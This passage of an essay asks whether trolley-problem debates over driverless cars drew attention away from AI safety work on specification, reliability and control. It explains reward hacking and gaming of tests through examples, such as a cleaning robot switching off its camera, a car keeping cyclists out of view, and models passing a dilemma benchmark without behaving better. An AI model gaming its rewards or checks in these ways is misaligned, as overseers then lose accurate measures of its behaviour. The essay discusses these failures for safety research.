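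The question most likely to have been neglected is the one Smith cared about most: how safe is safe enough? The German commission asked how much safer than a human driver a car must be for society to accept it, and how to measure this reliably. It required some improvement but didn't say how much or how to measure it. The working group on dilemmas may have used up time that could have gone into this question. It is at least as likely that the question was hard and that the commission, with no driverless fleet to study, had little evidence for an answer.

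### A rule worth having

The most convincing defence of this official attention is that it produced the ban on choosing between people by personal characteristics. When an interviewer asked Christoph Lütge, a member of the commission, whether a car should hit a child or an older person, he replied that cars should not decide by age, sex or physical condition, because human dignity is inviolable (TUM's *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*). Martinho and colleagues note that the ban contradicts the choices of Moral Machine users. It does fit Bigman and Gray's finding that most people chose equal treatment when it was offered as an option.

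Germany's approach also saves engineers some work. Templeton complained that many proposed dilemmas would require a car to have abilities it has no other use for, such as telling a child from a short adult or spotting whether a motorcyclist is wearing a helmet. He wanted governments to give developers rulings on the right behaviour and to limit their duties to following them. Germany has partly done this, so a company there doesn't need to build an age detector for use in crashes and can explain to an angry public why it didn't.

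Germany could perhaps have reached the same rule without trolley cases, since its constitution already protects human dignity and its constitutional court had ruled on hijacked planes. Still, somebody had to ask whether a car could rank people before anyone thought to forbid it. The Moral Machine and the voting program built from its data later showed that the prohibition addressed a real possibility, since researchers could design such a ranking.

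It stops a company from deliberately giving less weight to a person in a wheelchair, but not from selling a car that often fails to recognise wheelchairs. Preventing that would take a rule requiring companies to test how well their cars detect different kinds of people and to publish the results.

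## Whether dilemmas drew attention from specification, reliability and control in AI

In June 2016, the month when *Science* published the crash surveys and the Moral Machine opened, six researchers at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley posted *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016). The paper describes five ways in which an office-cleaning robot could do harm that its designers never intended. This list became a common starting point for AI safety, the field that tries to prevent such accidents. It covers much of what critics say the trolley problem displaced, so if the displacement reached beyond cars, it should be visible in how much attention these problems received.

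### Two agendas from the same month

The two papers have similar aims despite their different subjects. Bonnefon and colleagues wanted to "align moral algorithms with human values", and Amodei and colleagues wanted machines to do what their designers had in mind. But Bonnefon and colleagues thought designers still needed to know what people want, which a survey can find out. Amodei and colleagues assumed that the designer of a cleaning robot already knows, more or less, what a clean office is, and asked why the robot might still damage the office.

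The driving examples in this table are invented, but the others come from the paper.

| Problem | Cleaning robot | Driving version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Side effects | Knocks over a vase because that is quicker | Blocks an ambulance while making a fast, collision-free trip |
| Reward hacking | Switches off its camera so that it sees no mess | Keeps cyclists in its blind spot and so records fewer near misses |
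| Scalable oversight | Throws away a phone because nobody can check every item | Picks up bad habits in the 999 hours out of 1,000 that nobody reviews |
| Safe exploration | Tries a wet mop in an electrical outlet | Tries out late braking near a school |
| Distributional shift | Uses its office methods on a factory floor | Meets snow after training in a desert |

It is hard to design a scoring rule that prevents side effects. Suppose a robot gets 10 points for moving a box across a room and loses a point for every second it takes. If going through a vase takes four seconds and going round it takes six, the robot scores 6 for breaking the vase and 4 for sparing it. The designer can subtract 5 points for a broken vase, but would also need penalties for damage to the electrical sockets, the walls and everything else that nobody thought to list. With a general penalty for changes to the room,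 the robot would also try to stop people from moving their own chairs. It would be better to compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing, but doing nothing is a poor baseline for a robot halfway through carrying something heavy.

Reward hacking arises because designers can usually reward only a sign of what they want. An office that uses more bleach may well be cleaner, but a cleaning robot rewarded for using bleach can pour it down the drain. Oversight is difficult for a similar reason, since the best evaluation would come from somebody who spent hours inspecting the office, and nobody can do that for every training example. Amodei and colleagues suggest giving the robot this evaluation only occasionally and having it learn which easily observed signs, such as visible dirt, predict the result. The robot must also learn when those signs stop being reliable,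 for instance when it has swept the dirt under a rug.

On distributional shift, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) calls for systems that perform well in unfamiliar conditions or at least recognise that they are performing badly. Speech recognition programs of the time often did neither, mistranscribing noisy or accented speech with too much confidence.

Even if designers had a perfect answer to every trolley case, their car could still block an ambulance, miss cyclists in its blind spot, or hit someone while learning to brake. A ranking of victims helps only after the car has correctly recognised everyone and established that it must hit one of them. The ranking specifies a small part of the car's objective and does nothing to make the car pursue the rest.

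Oversight is the one problem where the two agendas overlap. The voting program built from Moral Machine answers used models of the voters instead of asking the voters. Amodei and colleagues similarly recommend training a program to predict people's verdicts and using the predictions when nobody is available to judge. So a researcher working on trolley cases could have been developing a tool that safety researchers wanted. But the voting program only had to pick from a short list of outcomes that somebody else had written. That leaves out the hardest part of oversight, which is that a cleaning robot can search for new ways to get good verdicts from an inaccurate judge.

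### What safety researchers wrote about trolley cases

Researchers working on specification, reliability and control mostly wrote very little about moral dilemmas. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", by Amodei and colleagues, lists privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy as related problems that deserve research, but not moral dilemmas. The paper does criticise the public discussion of AI accidents for a different distraction, its focus on extreme scenarios involving superintelligent machines. The researchers thought this could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision".

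An earlier agenda, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), did include machine ethics. It drew on a 2015 conference, and more than 8,000 people signed the accompanying open letter. It lists machine ethics as one of five examples under law and ethics, alongside liability, autonomous weapons, privacy and professional ethics. The first question under machine ethics is how a car should weigh a small probability of injuring someone against the near-certainty of expensive damage. This question is about risk and is much closer to Goodall's work than to the Moral Machine.

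Their computer science priorities are verification, validity, security and control, and they explain three of them with questions an engineer might ask: did I build the system right, did I build the right system, and if I built it wrong, can I fix it? A proof that a system is safe takes the form

if the environment satisfies φ, then the behaviour satisfies ψ

where φ stands for the designers' assumptions about the world and ψ for their requirements. The proof can be flawless and the system still dangerous, either because φ is false or because ψ is a bad requirement. Their example of a bad ψ is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible, which empties its container on the floor and cleans up the same dirt again. In a trolley case, φ is true by stipulation and the argument is about one clause of ψ. Uber's software in Tempe had trouble with φ, since it made no allowance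 for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

Russell and colleagues saw a role for ethicists alongside computer scientists, writing that developing simplified rules for a self-driving car in critical situations would probably require expertise from both.

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the field's standard textbook, says in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that people misunderstand him when they think he wants to give machines moral values for resolving dilemmas. By "value" he means, as economists do, how much somebody wants a thing, whether it is a pizza or paradise. He says a dilemma has good arguments on both sides, whereas "the survival of the human race is not a moral dilemma". Machines could get most dilemmas wrong, he says, without causing a catastrophe for humanity. Gardels reproduces the passage in *Human-Compatible AI*.

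This is a good argument about priorities if the worry is human extinction. But by the same reasoning, serious lesser harms would get little attention, because a fleet of cars that consistently put old people in more danger wouldn't be a catastrophe for humanity either. Russell also accepts, in his reply to Gardels, that when a machine's choice affects people with conflicting preferences, somebody or something has to decide how much weight to give each side. The passage doesn't mention trolley cases or accuse anyone of wasting time on them.

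When interviewers asked Russell about self-driving cars, he talked about reliability. In an interview with the Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs (2020), he imagined a taxi driver who works eight hours a day for ten years. That is about 100 million seconds, and a serious mistake is possible in any of them. A good driver gets through the ten years without one, which engineers would call "eight nines" of reliability, or 99.999999%. Six nines would mean a serious mistake every million seconds, or about every 35 days on the same working hours. Russell wanted nine nines before anyone accepted the technology.

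He also asked whether it is fair for companies to test immature cars on the public without consent, killing a few people in the process. His interviewer asked about governance and lost jobs. Neither brought up whom a car should hit, although the programme was about ethics and one would expect the subject to come up there if it were really inescapable.

On another podcast, Mindscape's *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*, Russell used driving to explain specification. A passenger who says "take me to the airport" doesn't mean at any cost. If an earthquake has brought down the bridge, they don't want a 200-mile detour that gets them there an hour after their flight has left. There is also no agreed definition of good driving, as anyone who has sat in a terrifying or maddeningly slow taxi knows. The example makes the critics' point better than most direct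 attacks on the trolley problem do, because it shows how much a designer must decide even for a trip where nobody is in danger.

Two machine-learning researchers, Sylvester and Raff (2018), criticised the trolley problem directly in *What About Applied Fairness?* They assume that practitioners will put only limited effort into ethics, and that engineers who think they must resolve a philosophical debate before building anything may drop ethics to save time and money. They argue that the trolley problem had acquired "an importance beyond the reality of their application", and they doubt that even an oracle with all the right answers would help. The car would have to give the oracle predictions of everybody's age and chance of dying, each with its own errors. Mechanical failure, one of the likelier causes of such a crash, might also stop the car from carrying out the oracle's instructions.

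Their account of how displacement could happen is believable, but they give no example of an engineer who gave up. Besides the trolley problem, they complain about arguments over the correct mathematical definition of fairness and about fairness methods with too many settings to adjust. By their own account, then, ethics could put off an engineer who had never heard of the trolley problem.

### Looking for displacement

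Funding records would be the most convincing evidence, because a grant can only be spent once. The acknowledgements in the two papers of June 2016 name some of the funders. Rahwan thanked Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, and his co-authors had support from a French research programme and the University of Oregon. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the safety paper, had a grant from the Future of Life Institute, and several of his co-authors worked for Google or OpenAI. Hoffman was also among OpenAI's first donors, so at least one donor supported both Rahwan and a safety-minded laboratory. Two acknowledgements can't settle much. A better test would check whether a funder with a fixed budget for AI and society gave grants for crash dilemmas in place of grants for other work. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

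Citations are also inconclusive. LaCroix lists dozens of articles that refer to Foot's 1967 paper in connection with driverless cars. The list shows that the subject attracted many writers, but not what they would otherwise have written about. A philosopher who had never heard of the Moral Machine would probably not have worked on reward hacking instead.

Displacement is more plausible inside machine ethics itself, according to LaCroix, because researchers who build supposedly ethical programs often test them on dilemmas, treating the dilemmas as a benchmark. In machine learning, a benchmark is a set of data together with a score. Benchmarks work well for recognising pictures, because whether a picture contains a cat is a matter of fact. With dilemmas, the score measures agreement with a survey. If a program matches 90% of the public's answers, a reader could easily take that as evidence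 that it behaves ethically, and a laboratory with a good score has less reason to look for failures that the benchmark omits. LaCroix warns that this misuse could be catastrophic, but doesn't document a case in which it led somebody to release a dangerous system.

A broad survey of AI ethics gives some evidence that dilemmas did not displace other problems. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics June 2020* (2020) has chapters on bias, disinformation, jobs, law, privacy and security, among others, but none on crash dilemmas. It also summarizes an article on "specification gaming", another name for reward hacking. This is one institute's selection from one quarter, and much of it is about the pandemic. Still, if trolley cases had dominated AI ethics by then, people who read the literature every week would probably have given them a chapter.

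The same report summarises a similar argument about robot rights, that discussing them "takes away focus and perhaps resources" from people whom AI systems already harm. In 2023, critics of an open letter on the dangers of powerful AI said it drew attention away from current risks and towards speculative ones. Roff makes a similar complaint in calling the trolley problem "a death knell of any serious conversation" about ethics and autonomous cars. All of these complaints could be right, but people tend to make them about whichever topic they find least useful, and hardly anyone measures whether that topic diverts attention.

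In American news articles from 2022 to 2024, Allaham and colleagues found that the safety and failures of AI systems appeared about as often as discrimination (both 20%) and misinformation (19.5%). The least covered of their seven categories was how people use AI, which includes relying on it too much and losing control over decisions. Even in Britain, where this category got the most coverage, only 10.8% of articles raised it. Control therefore received little attention, but the most covered categories were economic and environmental harm and deliberate misuse. Trolley cases are unlikely to account for much of the coverage of either.

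### Why safety might have been neglected anyway

Warnings about specification are much older than the driverless car dilemma. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote that if we can't interfere with a machine once it is running, we had better be sure that the purpose we put into it is the one we really want. Amodei and colleagues mention a proposal, made more than 20 years before their paper, to formalize Asimov's rule that robots must not harm people. Few researchers followed these up, and for most of that time no newspaper was publishing articles about whom a car should kill. The causes of the neglect before 2012 could easily have persisted afterwards.

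Amodei and colleagues suggest that these problems had received so little study because the machines weren't capable enough. A program has to act in complicated surroundings before it has many side effects, and it needs some sophistication to game its reward in a dangerous way. Designers can usually notice and correct a simple system's mistakes without much harm. This explanation fits the dates better than the idea that trolley dilemmas drew attention away.

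AI safety also had a lurid thought experiment. Quanta Magazine (2020) begins an article on Russell's ideas with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's superintelligent robot, which is told to make paper clips and turns the whole world into a paper clip factory. The magazine notes that one could dismiss this as academic, then turns to YouTube's recommendations. A reader in 2016 who knew only one story about AI safety probably knew one like this. It illustrates a badly specified goal, which the trolley problem doesn't, but it may have made the subject sound like science fiction to people who would have taken an example about a cleaning robot seriously.

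Safety researchers also overlooked some problems for reasons unrelated to philosophers' dilemmas. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matches three of the 2016 problems with real cases to identify aspects that existing frameworks don't adequately address. The Tempe crash suggests what these might be. Uber's software had problems of the kind on the 2016 list, but the list doesn't cover a company with no safety department leaving one person alone in a car at night. The agenda has since grown. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes a 2022 survey by Hendrycks and others that includes monitoring AI systems and "systemic safety", the safety of the wider setting in which people use them.

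After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, millions of people could watch a program invent facts or ignore an instruction. They no longer had to imagine such failures in a cleaning robot. Interest in AI safety rose sharply over the next few years. The chatbots are a much more obvious cause of this than the trolley problem's fall from fashion, which a critic could cite instead. One test would be to look at news outlets that had never run a story about crash dilemmas. If their safety coverage grew just as quickly, the trolley problem's decline probably had little to do with it.

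### Trolley cases put to language models

Researchers have also used the trolley problem to test chatbots. In *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2024) rewrote the website's crash scenarios as text and had GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 choose between the outcomes. The models' choices broadly matched the public's preference for saving humans over pets and more people over fewer, though PaLM 2 and Llama 2 differed from human answers elsewhere. The models' preferences also tended to be more extreme than people's.

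Moral Machine users spared the young over the old in about three quarters of pairings. A model that did so every time would match the direction of the public's preference but overstate its strength, and a car that followed the model would never spare the older person.

Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems*, tested 19 models in more than 100 languages and reworded the prompts to see whether the answers stayed the same. How closely a model matched human preferences varied considerably with the language. A model's answer about sparing the young may therefore depend on whether the question is in English or Swahili, which makes it hard to attribute a single view to the model.

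These experiments are useful for finding prejudice. If a model gives different answers about executives and homeless people, its developer should want to know, since someone may be using the same model to sort job applications. The experiments are much less useful as a test of safety, because the model gets accurate descriptions of two outcomes and only has to name one. Most of the problems on the 2016 list arise when a system can act and finds an option its designers didn't think of.

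### Training a model to advise on dilemmas

One recent result complicates the idea that dilemmas and safety compete. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older versions of Anthropic's Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour fell to about zero on one test that used fictional dilemmas. The improvement carried over to a rather different situation, since the training examples put a person in the difficult position and the test put the AI in it.

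The researchers also trained directly on cases like those in the test, which improved scores on the test but not results on separate audits. This supports LaCroix's warning about benchmarks, because a model can learn to pass a test of dilemmas without behaving better elsewhere. It also suggests that thinking through a dilemma with somebody may teach a model more than a list of correct verdicts. Furey and Martin hoped for something similar from their students at Lowell. But advising a person on an ethical problem is different from choosing who dies, and the study is not evidence that training Claude on the 40 million choices recorded by the Moral Machine would have made it safer.

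### What the public and lawmakers worry about

Polls on AI in general cover different fears from the driverless car surveys. In a Pew Research Center report from April 2025, about two thirds of American adults were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI. A little over half were highly concerned about job losses, and a similar share about biased decisions. Pew chose the risks that people rated, so this doesn't show what they would have mentioned unprompted. But inaccurate information is a problem of reliability, and many Americans were evidently worried about it even after a decade of trolley headlines.

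General AI laws have also concentrated on issues other than dilemmas. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 bans a few uses, such as social scoring. It requires makers of systems it classes as high-risk, including those that screen job applicants, to manage risks, check their data and achieve suitable accuracy and robustness. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they handle catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns.

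Neither law has a rule about whom a machine should sacrifice. The European Act leaves cars mostly to separate vehicle regulations, which do have such a rule. For high-risk systems, the Act requires that a person be able to intervene and stop the machine, an option the Moral Machine did not offer its users.
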